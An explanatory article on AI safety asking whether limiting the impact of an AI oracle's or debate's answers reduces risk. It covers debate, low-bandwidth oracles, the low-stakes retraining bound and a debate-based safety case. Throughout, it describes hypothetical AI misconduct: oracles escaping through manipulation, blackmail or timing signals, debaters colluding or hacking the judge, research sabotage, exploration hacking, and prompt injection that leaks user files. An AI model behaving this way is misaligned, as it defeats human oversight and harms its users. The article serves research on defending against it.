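# Low-impact questions: does limiting the consequences of an AI's answer make the answer safer?

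## The 2020 exchange about debate that raised the question

In AI safety, a low-impact question is one whose answer can change little in the world, whatever that answer is. Such questions interest people who worry about powerful AI because they suggest an easy precaution. If nobody knows how to make an AI's answers trustworthy, users can at least avoid asking it questions where a bad answer would do much damage.

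An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A bad answer is false, misleading or harmful to act on, whether the AI gave it by mistake or on purpose. Impact is how much an answer can change the world, for better or worse. Stakes are the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes an answer could bring about. They are high for a question about how to run a country's power grid and normally low for one about tonight's dinner.

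In an online comment in 2020, Vojtěch Kovařík stated the precaution and, in the next sentence, expressed a doubt about it. Kovařík, who posts on the forum LessWrong as VojtaKovarik, came to AI alignment from mathematics and game theory. The comment was on Kovařík's own post about debate, a method in which two AIs argue for and against an answer and a human judge picks the winner.

### Answers that nobody can check

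Developers often train AI systems on human judgement. People mark the outputs they like, and training makes the system produce more like them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the OpenAI paper that proposed debate, described the limits of this approach. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still assess the result. For some harder tasks, they cannot tell a good result from a bad one, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

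Hiring an expert raises the same difficulty. *Writeup*, a progress report on debate from February 2020, considers a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has little reason to get the answers right and can get by with lazy, wrong ones. Human ratings would be just as poor a guide for training an AI that knew more physics than the people rating it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, start from the same concern in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They write that once AI systems match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, people may no longer be able to judge the systems' actions efficiently, which would make human feedback less effective.

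Kovařík used pancakes to explain the problem. In the example, you have a powerful optimiser, a system that finds ways to increase whatever quantity someone connects it to. You turn it into an oracle by giving it a reward of 1 when you like its answer and 0 when you don't. The example assumes that the oracle will not break out of its box or tamper with its reward, and that it cares only about the reward for its answer. You ask it what to eat this evening, and it suggests pancakes. Pancakes seem fine, but you would like some other foods better, so it is unclear whether the answer should get a 1 or a 0.

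A more serious problem than settling for a mediocre dinner is that the oracle optimises for answers that seem good when they are judged. Kovařík did not attribute this to malice. A person's approval is easy to connect to the reward, but nobody has a definition of "actually good" that could be connected instead. Because people do not know everything, many answers that seem good to them would have disastrous consequences if acted upon. An answer suggesting pancakes might overlook a guest's egg allergy. The hidden flaw in a plan for a new drug or bank regulation could be much worse, and the person approving the plan would be no better placed to notice it.

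### Two copies, one judge

Kovařík built debate from two fixes to this oracle. The first is to put the question to two copies of the optimiser and reward the copy whose answer the judge prefers, tossing a coin if the judge is indifferent. People find comparisons easier than absolute scores. For example, they know that they prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but it is odd to ask them to rate vanilla from 0 to 10. The second fix is to have one copy look for flaws in the other's proposal. If the judge accepts that the critic has found a flaw, the critic gets 1 and the answerer gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

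The critic helps with flaws that a person would never have found but can recognise once someone points them out. It does not help with flaws that the person cannot confirm even then, or that the critic cannot find either. Some things also look like flaws and are not, which would give the critic too easy a time, so the answerer needs a right of reply. Join the two repairs and the result is roughly the game that Irving and colleagues had defined two years before:

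1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater maximises its own chance of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question of where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument, each choosing the strongest next step, so the judge never sees a full list of considerations about beaches, prices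 and February weather. Irving and colleagues hoped that the outcome of this one line would show which side would win if the whole tree of arguments were explored.

A mathematical example shows how a weak judge might settle a hard question this way. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, too many to count. Alice gives a total for the whole range and a total for the lower half, and subtracting one from the other gives her figure for the upper half. If her overall total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks the part he thinks she has wrong, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge tests whether that number is prime and declares the winner, using only addition, subtraction and that one test. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that,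 with perfect play and enough rounds, a judge who can carry out only quick checks (polynomial-time computations) can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. The same judge assessing a lone AI's answers can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. They offered this result as an analogy, since a human judge is not an algorithm.

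With real judges, whether debate works depends entirely on what they called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that claim holds in a given setting has to be tested by experiment.

Kovařík's post, *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, was mainly about the fifth rule. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Debate (AI safety technique)*, dates it to 3 July 2020. Kovařík argued that well-meant changes to the rewards could wreck the method. For example, a debater might notice a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but also create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater will speak up if a confused judge means a draw. But if the designers penalise both sides for an inconclusive debate, which sounds like a sensible way to encourage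 clarity, the debater does better to keep quiet, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

### Allowing only safe questions

From the outside, a debate is an oracle that takes a question and returns the winning answer. Kovařík thought it was safer than a naive oracle because a debater who offers an obviously flawed answer will lose. How much safer depends on the judge. For example, Kovařík was not sure that a debate in the Middle Ages would have given the right answer to whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

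This led to a one-paragraph proposal in the post for debate with "child safety on". Kovařík expected debate to be definitely safe for some questions and unsafe for others, with a third, mixed group in which nobody can tell the safe questions from the unsafe ones. The practical course would be to find the largest possible class of questions for which there are strong reasons, ideally a proof, to believe that debate is safe, and to allow only those. The open question is how useful debate would be under that restriction, since the permitted questions might include none that anyone needed to ask.

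The post did not say what makes a question safe. A reader asked about this in the comments, suggesting that it might depend mostly on the downstream consequences of the answers, or more on the instrumental goals that a question gives the debaters, meaning things they would pursue in order to win.

Kovařík said that the matter needed more thought, but distinguished two independent axes, the potential impact of an answer and the likelihood that it will be bad. Kovařík said that questions with smaller consequences are inherently safer, for the trivial reason that less can happen, as long as the judge can avoid being hacked (won over by manipulation rather than by the merits of the answer). "But this feels like a cheating answer", Kovařík added, and called the likelihood of a bad answer the more interesting axis.

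That preference fits Kovařík's earlier work. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of debate and proposed grading a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This measures how often debate goes wrong, but not how much harm follows when it does.

Most of the reply therefore dealt with the likelihood axis, along which questions differ in how far people can trust their own judgement. Kovařík put mathematical proofs at the safe end and questions that are vague or play on human biases at the other, such as how people should decide on the future of the universe, or where Kovařík should go for a vacation. A reasonable way of curing cancer might fall somewhere in between, "probably safe, but I wouldn't bet all my money on it".

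Very little depends on the vacation question, but Kovařík rated it very likely unsafe, alongside the question about the future of the universe, because the sorting considered only the likelihood of an unsafe answer. A cure for cancer would change a great deal, yet that question was rated less likely to be unsafe. Someone deciding which questions to permit would therefore draw up quite different lists depending on whether they sorted by likelihood or by impact. Irving and colleagues had used the same vacation question to show debate working, but their illustration assumed a judge who can rank any two destinations correctly once the relevant facts are out, which Kovařík did not claim to be.

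Nobody replied directly to the reader's other suggestion, about the goals that a question gives the debaters. The assumption that nobody hacks the judge had already excluded most of it from the discussion.

### What the two axes take for granted

Elsewhere in the comments, Kovařík discussed that kind of assumption further when a commenter objected that training may give the two debaters goals that look opposed but aren't. If the reward comes when a human finger presses a button and current flows through a wire, one AI might end up wanting fingers near the button, and the other might want no current in the wire. Both get what they want if they jointly persuade the human to unplug the button and then press it. Kovařík agreed that this could happen and divided the work of making debate safe into three sub-problems.

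- **Sub-problem A** is to ensure that the debaters want nothing except for the human to select them as the winner, and that they pursue this only by using words as words. A magic word that made the judge collapse onto the reward button would not count.
- **Sub-problem B** is to ensure, once A is solved, that the debaters win by convincing the judge that their answer is better. They must not collude so that both collect the reward, and if one of them could brainwash the judge, the other must be able and motivated to prevent it.
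- **Sub-problem C** is to ensure, once A and B are solved, that the answers of which the judge becomes convinced are safe and useful.

Kovařík regarded A as a problem for any advanced AI, with or without an opponent, and thought that anyone relying on the second debater to solve it had already made a mistake. Relying on the second debater for B and C is fine, and is more or less the point of having one. As an example of work on B, Kovařík cited *The "AI Debate" Debate* (Cohen, 2020), published the day before Kovařík's own post. In it, Michael Cohen worried that each debater has an incentive to trick the human into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in that debater's favour. Cohen was much less worried about judges picking the wrong answer, since people could survive that and try another way of judging.

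The two axes belong to sub-problem C. They sort questions by what can go wrong when the debaters play as intended and the judge is not manipulated but still reaches a bad answer. Kovařík assumed that sub-problems A and B were solved when calling low-impact questions inherently safer. An oracle that fails at B might use even a trivial question as an opportunity to do something else.

The purpose of debate is also ambiguous. In Kovařík's post, people ask a question, the debaters argue, and people act on the winning answer, so it is natural to ask which questions to allow. Irving and colleagues instead meant debate as a way to train the AI, which could then answer without debating once it was in use. The two uses were still causing confusion years later, when Kovařík (2024) complained in *What is the purpose and application of AI Debate?* of a lack of shared understanding about how people intended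 to use the method. The difference matters considerably for low-impact questions, because a bad answer that does no harm can still be useful if somebody notices it and trains on it.

People who have thought about limiting impact hold roughly three views on whether Kovařík was right to call it cheating. Some consider it a real safeguard, valuable especially because it works whatever the AI wants. Others, drawing on Paul Christiano's work on what he calls the low-stakes setting, think small stakes help only when combined with training that keeps correcting the AI. The rest agree that it is cheating, because debate was supposed to make answers trustworthy where they matter, and asking only questions whose answers don't matter avoids that problem without solving it.

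## The case that limiting impact lowers risk whatever the AI wants

Kovařík's two axes can be treated as the probability of a bad answer, p, and the stakes, L, which measure potential impact by how much someone could lose. People who see low impact as a real safeguard start from the fact that expected loss is p times L, and that users can often control L even when they know nothing about p.

### An upper limit on the loss

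Suppose a good answer causes no loss and a bad one causes a loss of at most L. If p is the probability of a bad answer, the expected loss from asking a question (the average over many such questions) is at most p × L. Since p cannot exceed 1, the expected loss cannot exceed L. This limit requires no assumptions about the AI, so it holds even if the AI is confused, dishonest or hostile and picks the worst available answer every time.

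For example, a company asks a wholly untrustworthy AI which supplier should get an order for office chairs, and the worst choice would waste £1,000. Even if the AI is wrong every time (p = 1), the expected loss is at most £1,000. A bank asks a far better AI, one that errs once in a million times, about a trade with £1 billion at stake. The bank's expected loss is a millionth of £1 billion, which is also £1,000. By this measure, the company's question is no riskier than the bank's.

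In other respects the company is better off. It can lose at most £1,000, whereas the bank could lose £1 billion in one go. The company can also read its figure off the order form, while the bank must rely on an error rate that is very hard to establish. Even three million test questions answered without error would give only about 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below one in a million, and only if the real questions resembled the test questions.

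A hostile AI could answer well in tests and save its bad answers for when they would do most damage. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, calculate the expected loss in a similar case, where an attacker tries to get forbidden output from a language model. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets forbidden output past the safeguards, and λ the least damage such an output does. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds and each success costs at least £1 billion, the expected loss is at least £100,000 per use. Reducing λ would lower this minimum, but improving the error rate in ordinary use would not, because that rate is not in the formula.

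An AI that chooses when to give a bad answer is in much the same position as the attacker. A low measured p then gives little assurance on a high-stakes question, but a low L still limits the damage. Kovařík called low-impact questions safer for a "trivial reason". On this view, the triviality is an advantage because the reason does not depend on a theory of what the AI wants or on a judge who can detect its lies.

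### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) take this reasoning furthest with the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They started from the point that confining an AI to answering questions does not make it safe, since the answers themselves affect the world. A capable oracle might gain more control by feigning kindness to its keepers, by bribing or blackmailing them, or by giving advice whose consequences eventually lead to its release. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an earlier paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for the same point, that isolating an AI as an oracle is not much of a guarantee if its aims conflict with those of its users.

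Nobody knows how persuasive such an AI would be, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst. In their model, a person asks a question and the oracle picks one output from everything it could write. Most outputs end the episode and earn the oracle some reward. At least one output, which they call e, eventually frees the oracle, and freedom brings it the highest possible reward. They don't specify what e contains, but it might be a threat or a useful-looking blueprint with a hidden purpose. Any oracle intelligent enough to find e will choose it. They justified this pessimism by arguing that a design that is safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones.

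They offered two remedies. The counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The low-bandwidth oracle, which matters more here, may only choose from a list of permitted answers. The users draw up the list before they ask the question, leaving out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. The oracle cannot give e, even if it still wants to, because e is not on the list.

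With e gone, an oracle that wants reward does best by choosing the permitted answer with the highest reward, and the users can set the rewards so that this is also the most useful answer. Suppose the list names n companies and the question is whose shares will perform best over the next week. The users wait a week, rank the companies and give the oracle a reward of (n − r) / (n − 1), where r is the rank of the company it chose. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The safety of this arrangement does not depend on what the oracle wants, but its usefulness does. An oracle with no interest in the reward might pick companies at random, and the users would lose whatever they had invested on its advice.

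Armstrong gave a more ambitious example in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. A funder of AI safety work has a million projects to choose from. The oracle names one, and the funder backs that project and another picked at random. After a year, the funder rewards the oracle if its project did better. The funder does not need to define success in advance, only to judge which project was more successful. Choosing one project from a million conveys about 20 bits of information, as much as the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions.

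### Checking every possible answer

When users want an answer that they could not have listed in advance, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. The limit has to be very tight if anyone is to check every message it allows, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. Five bits allow only 32 messages, but a hundred characters of lower-case letters and spaces allow about 10^143, far too many to check. The strictest version lets the oracle answer only yes or no to a single question, and Armstrong and O'Rourke thought it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released.

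Paul Christiano had reached a similar design in 2010, in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. He imagined a brilliant genie in a bottle that hates its owner and wants to destroy human civilisation. The owner can fit the bottle with a filter. Letting through only valid mathematical proofs is not enough, since the genie could encode a threat in a valid proof. Christiano's filter therefore reports only whether the genie found a proof. The genie can then send only one bit, and the owner can think through both outcomes beforehand.

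Even then, the genie could send a signal by choosing when to reply. To prevent this, Christiano's filter accepts messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when it ends. Christiano also proposed recovering a whole proof by putting many such questions to a succession of genies, but dropped that part after readers pointed out ways the genies might cooperate.

Amer and colleagues explain mathematically why a finite list of outputs is easier to filter than free text. A perfect software filter would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the number of possible outputs is finite, such a filter exists, because it could in principle store the correct verdict for each output. If a model can produce any string, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can decide which strings break the rule. No such algorithm exists for some rules, including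 a rule against programs that would ever perform a harmful action.

This does not prove that nobody can filter out manipulative messages, because their result on harmful messages concerns an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly. They point out that it is not a theorem about persuasion. A limit of a hundred characters also makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a perfect filter for them exists, but knowing this does not help anyone build it. The practical advantage of a short list is that people can look at every item.

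This is a stronger safeguard than calling a question minor. What to eat tonight is a minor question because the expected answers, such as pancakes or soup, are minor. But an oracle that can write anything could reply with e instead, and the stakes would then be whatever e can bring about. If the oracle must choose from a list of pancakes, soup and curry, the user can check each option first and remove the pancakes because a guest is allergic to eggs. L is then the difference in value between the best and worst meals left on the list.

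A short list of answers does not guarantee low stakes, though. Whether to launch a missile is a yes-or-no question, and acting on one of the two answers could kill millions of people. Armstrong and O'Rourke checked the list for only one danger, the oracle's release. Anyone who wants to keep losses small in general needs a list short enough to check, and must also make sure that the result would be tolerable if people acted on its worst item.

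### Why the reward must end with each question

Vetting individual answers fails if the oracle cares about its total reward over a hundred questions, because it could give a hundred answers that are each harmless but together lead to its escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore considered it crucial that the reward be episodic, meaning that the oracle should care only about the reward for its next answer and not about the state of the world many questions later. *Contest* specifies that the oracle runs for one episode, receives its reward by the end of it and gets no further questions before then.

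Michael Cohen and two colleagues developed this point in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). By default, an AI trained on rewards has a reason to gain power over the world, since power would let it control its own reward. In their design, the AI picks its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode. Nothing it does to the outside world can raise that reward, so it gains nothing by interfering.

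Ending the reward with each question also works only if the AI has the right beliefs about its reward. The AI learns its picture of the world from experience, and might come to think that its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the one its operator gives. It could then still see a point in interfering. The list of allowed answers doesn't depend on how the AI turns out in this way, because a yes-or-no oracle with the wrong beliefs can still only answer yes or no.

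### The same idea in working software

Developers now restrict AIs to short lists of answers to guard against a more ordinary danger, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or email so that an AI reading it will follow them. An AI taken over this way is a reasonable model of a hostile oracle, because its user can no longer assume anything about its aims.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model does the whole job, instructions hidden in a malicious file could lead it to send private documents to the attacker. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file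 is then mistaken for an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by supplying a fake one.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues generalized the rule in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). One model reads the untrusted material but cannot act. It can pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which can act. The designer checks that every item on the list is safe, and a cap on the number of values passed at once keeps the first model from using them to spell out a message. In their shopping assistant, the first model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The second model sees the scores but not the reviews. The attacks' success rate fell to zero in this assistant, a calendar scheduler and a program for fixing software bugs.

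Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) come closest to Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimism in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. They assume that once a model reads an attacker's text, the attacker controls its output completely. Their web-browsing agent therefore never sees text from strangers. Instead, it puts questions to an isolated model that can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a list. None of the attacks they tried got an instruction through to the agent. On ten purpose-built websites, the agent completed its tasks as well as an unprotected one did, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

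The attackers in these tests were people, far less able than the oracle Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind. Their lower ability matters less than it might seem, because the protection comes from limiting what the isolated model can return, not from how well it resists attack. A measured rate of zero mainly confirms that the software enforces this limit.

Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still make the isolated model return a false answer of the permitted type, for example that a software issue is marked as critical when it is not. An attacker can also trick the agent into picking the wrong item from several candidates and acting on it. The restriction rules out instructions that nobody foresaw, but the harm from a wrong choice still depends on what the agent does with it.

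The restriction also makes the AI less useful. *Contest* concedes that users of a low-bandwidth oracle cannot ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify their terms. Nikolić and colleagues' agent could not report what new feature somebody had requested, because that takes a sentence. It could do such tasks when the isolated model was allowed to return free text that the user had approved, but its security then depended on the user spotting malicious text, which is the kind of human judgement that a list is meant to make unnecessary. A list can also make people less safe. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking harmless outputs may withhold a warning or a remedy, and an oracle that can only choose from a list cannot report a danger that the list leaves out.

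### Three conditions for the limit to hold

Someone who accepts all this can rely on L as a ceiling only under three conditions.

The argument assumes that all the effects of an answer pass through its intended use. The £1,000 in the chair example is what the company loses by ordering from the wrong supplier. It does not cover the harm if the answer persuades an employee to connect the AI to the company's bank account, or if the AI sends a signal through the timing of its reply. If such a route exists, the possible loss depends on what the AI can do through it, not on the price of chairs. In debate, Kovařík's proviso that nobody hacks the judge rules out some of these routes. The proviso matters more for a debate over a yes-or-no question than for a low-bandwidth oracle, because the judge reads free-form arguments from both sides before choosing.

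Effects must also not accumulate across questions, because the limit p × L applies to only one. If a company asks a thousand questions with stakes of £1,000 each, it could lose £1 million if the harms add up, and the harms could also combine into something worse. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine users who trust any message of up to five bits and want a ten-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for each half. The users have vetted 32 messages, but the two halves together can form 1,024, and oracles that colluded could assemble a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose asking for the second half only after checking and rewarding the first, which is possible only if the first half can be checked separately.

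Finally, someone must know L before asking the question. The loss cannot exceed the true stakes, but users decide what to ask based on their estimate of those stakes. If they believe that a question has stakes of £1,000 and the real figure is £1 million, they may put it to an AI that they would not trust with £1 million. Users of a low-bandwidth oracle need the same knowledge earlier, when they decide which answers are safe to list or how short a message must be to do no harm. Designs that penalise an AI for its impact also need a reliable measure of that impact. Users cannot simply ask the AI which questions are minor, because the limit would then depend on whether the AI had answered that question honestly.

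## The case that low stakes help only in combination with training

The limit p × L covers only one question, and losses can add up over many. In 2021, Paul Christiano described conditions under which the total loss would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Each decision must matter little, and the developers must keep retraining the AI on the decisions it has just made. Without retraining, small losses would continue at the same rate for as long as anyone used the AI. If the stakes were high, one decision could do irreversible damage before the developers could retrain it.

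### A deliberately easier problem

Christiano was looking for a good research problem, not recommending a way to use AI. Alignment includes finding a good objective to train an AI on and making sure the AI pursues it reliably, even in strange circumstances. Christiano wanted to work only on the objective, so he looked for a setting in which reliability would require little separate work.

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition is stricter than the one for Kovařík's low-impact question, which limits the effect of one answer. In a low-stakes setting, a short run of bad decisions must also do little harm, and AIs must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people.

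These conditions concern the world, not the AI's character. Christiano liked this because it makes the low-stakes assumption hard to abuse. Some real tasks do have low stakes, whereas assuming that the AI is trying to do the right thing assumes away much of the problem. A researcher still has to deal with any high stakes that the training method itself creates.

Christiano thought the low-stakes problem was certainly no harder than the full one, and that solving it would be real progress. It would still leave the problem of catastrophes, which nobody yet knew how to state as precisely. He also didn't think low stakes made AI harmless, since many small changes that nobody understands can also make a situation worse.

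### Why unfamiliar situations matter less

Developers usually train an AI on past examples and then put it to use. If it later encounters situations unlike those examples, a change researchers call distributional shift, it may behave badly. It might make a mistake, or it might have behaved well only during training. To guard against this in advance, developers would have to think of every tricky situation.

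In the low-stakes setting they can correct the AI afterwards instead. Imagine an AI that answers a shop's customer emails when the shop recalls a faulty kettle:

1. Emails about the recall start to arrive. The AI has never seen any like them and answers some of them badly.
2. The shop's staff assess those answers.
3. The developers retrain the AI on the assessed answers.
4. The AI answers recall emails better, until something else new comes up and the cycle starts again.

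Each bad answer leads to a refund or an apology, so the shop loses little while the AI is being retrained. The same reasoning applies to an AI that has been waiting for a chance to misbehave. Its first bad decisions become training data, and retraining changes its behaviour before it has done much harm. If the first bad decision could shut the shop down, the shop might not survive long enough to retrain the AI.

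### What the bound says

Christiano made the argument precise with three quantities. T is the total number of decisions. ρ is the largest difference in value between two possible outputs for any one decision, assuming the AI decides well from then on. k is the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the results of an earlier one. The AI can therefore do at most ρk damage before developers can retrain it.

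The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that always decides well, to at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T).

The first step splits the total loss into losses from single decisions. Suppose there are three decisions, where G is a good decision and A is what the AI does. In the sequence of histories GGG, AGG, AAG, AAA, each history differs from the one before it in a single decision, and only good decisions follow that one. The total loss is the difference in value between GGG and AAA, which is the sum of the three differences between neighbouring histories. None of those differences can exceed ρ. Developers can therefore reduce the total loss by training the AI to do well at each decision separately, without working out how its mistakes interact.

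For this to work, ρ has to hold at every point in the sequence, whatever state the earlier decisions have left the world in. Leaving a door unlocked does no harm if only good decisions follow. The loss occurs at the later decision to walk through the door, which may matter far more than anyone assumed when estimating ρ.

The second step uses a standard result about online learning, in which a system learns from its decisions as it makes them. Suppose each round of training moves the AI a step of size s towards the behaviour that would have done better. Getting from bad behaviour to good then takes about 1/s rounds, so smaller steps take longer. Large steps make the AI overreact to each new example, which adds a loss of roughly s in each of the T rounds. The total loss is about 1/s + sT, which is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Allowing for the size of each loss and for the delay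 gives ρk√T.

If ρ = 1 and k = 100, then ignoring the constant, the loss over 1 million decisions is at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is at most 100 × 10,000 = 1 million, or 0.01 per decision. An AI that always made the worst choice could lose 1 per decision, so retraining has removed at least 90 per cent of the possible loss in the first case and 99 per cent in the second.

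For the first 10,000 decisions, the bound does not limit the loss, because it allows a loss of 1 per decision, which is the maximum possible. During that period, only the low stakes protect the user.

### What the argument assumes

The reasoning assumes that developers score each decision by its true value. Christiano acknowledged that they can't, because whether a decision was right may depend on facts that come out years later. He therefore lowered the target to doing as well as an aligned AI in expectation, given what people know at the time. A wrong score does much more damage than a late one. If the shop's staff give high scores to polite but false answers about the kettle, retraining makes the AI give more of them.

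Christiano wanted to isolate the problem of finding a good way to score decisions, which is also the problem debate is meant to solve. On this view, debate is still needed when stakes are low, but its task is easier because the scores need only be good enough to improve the AI's average behaviour on the decisions that actually come up.

The proof of the √T result also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. Neural network losses are not convex. Christiano replied that if training fails to find the best settings, this should hurt aligned and misaligned AIs alike, and that the fair comparison is with the best AI that training could find. He also said that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory. His expectation that both kinds of AI would be hurt alike is reasonable but unproven, and it depends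 on a good AI being about as easy for training to find as a bad one.

### A plan for using debate inside an AI company

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues applied Christiano's argument to a specific deployment by sketching a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch has hypothetical details and gaps that future research would have to fill. It concerns an AI that is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

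The company would use two copies of the AI:

- **The oracle copy** talks to the developers and helps them to brainstorm and plan research. It cannot run code. The company logs and monitors the conversations, partly to catch attempts at manipulation.
- **The agent copy** does the research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions and let it work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, which might replace one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

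The company would also ask only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, excluding any that call for value judgements. Buhl and colleagues give the example of asking for a good rule for storing context when an AI operates a computer. They expect human judges to have less systematic bias on such questions. In Kovařík's terms, this restriction makes a bad answer less likely, while the isolation and the resets limit its impact.

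Debate trains the AI both before and after the company starts using it. Debaters argue about every answer from the oracle and every action by the agent, for example whether it is the right next step. The developers retrain both copies every k steps, using the same kind of reward as before.

As an extra check on a finished paper, a version of the AI trained for the purpose debates it n times, and the company uses the paper only if every verdict is favourable. If one debate misses a flaw one time in ten, and the misses are independent, five debates will all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if the same flaw fools the judge every time, five debates are no better than one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this, because when several AI judges voted, their errors were not independent. For one small model, five votes instead of one raised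 accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent, and mixing models from different families did not by itself make the errors independent.

### The four claims

The safety case depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well. More exactly, it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the AI makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
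3. While the AI is in use, retraining keeps its error rate from drifting above ε, which is slightly higher than ε′.
4. An AI with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The main threat to claim 1 is exploration hacking, where an AI avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed. If the opponent's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. They admit that nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

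Claim 2 relies on the hope behind debate, that following one line of argument gives the same result as exploring the whole tree of arguments. Buhl and colleagues add the hypothesis that exploring the whole tree, with a judge assessing every branch, would mostly reach the truth. Following one line fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument so complicated that neither debater can find the flaw, even if both know there is one.

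They hoped to rely on a new form of debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes. One AI, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. An honest prover can always win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities would not change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computing power. If an argument is unstable, the procedure returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

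The phrase "on average" matters for safety. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that this form of debate offers only average-case guarantees, and proposes another form with worst-case guarantees. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the original debate paper and the safety case sketch, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods of this kind would work reliably at scale.

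Claim 3 is Christiano's argument about retraining. It holds only if the developers retrain often enough and update every copy of the AI, and if the AI cannot switch the retraining off.

### The part of the loss that does not shrink

Christiano's bound assumes perfect scores, but claim 2 allows for mistakes. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues therefore extend the bound to O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The first term is the loss during learning, as before. The second is the loss from errors that remain after training. There are about ε′T of these errors, and each can cause a loss of up to ρ.

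Dividing by T gives the loss per decision, which is ρk/√T + ρε′. The first part shrinks as the company uses the AI more, but the second stays the same. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, and again ignoring constants, the figures are:

| Decisions (T) | Learning, per decision | Remaining errors, per decision | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
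| 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |

More retraining will not get the loss below 0.001 per decision, because the judge is rewarding the mistakes that remain. Reducing it further requires better judging or lower stakes.

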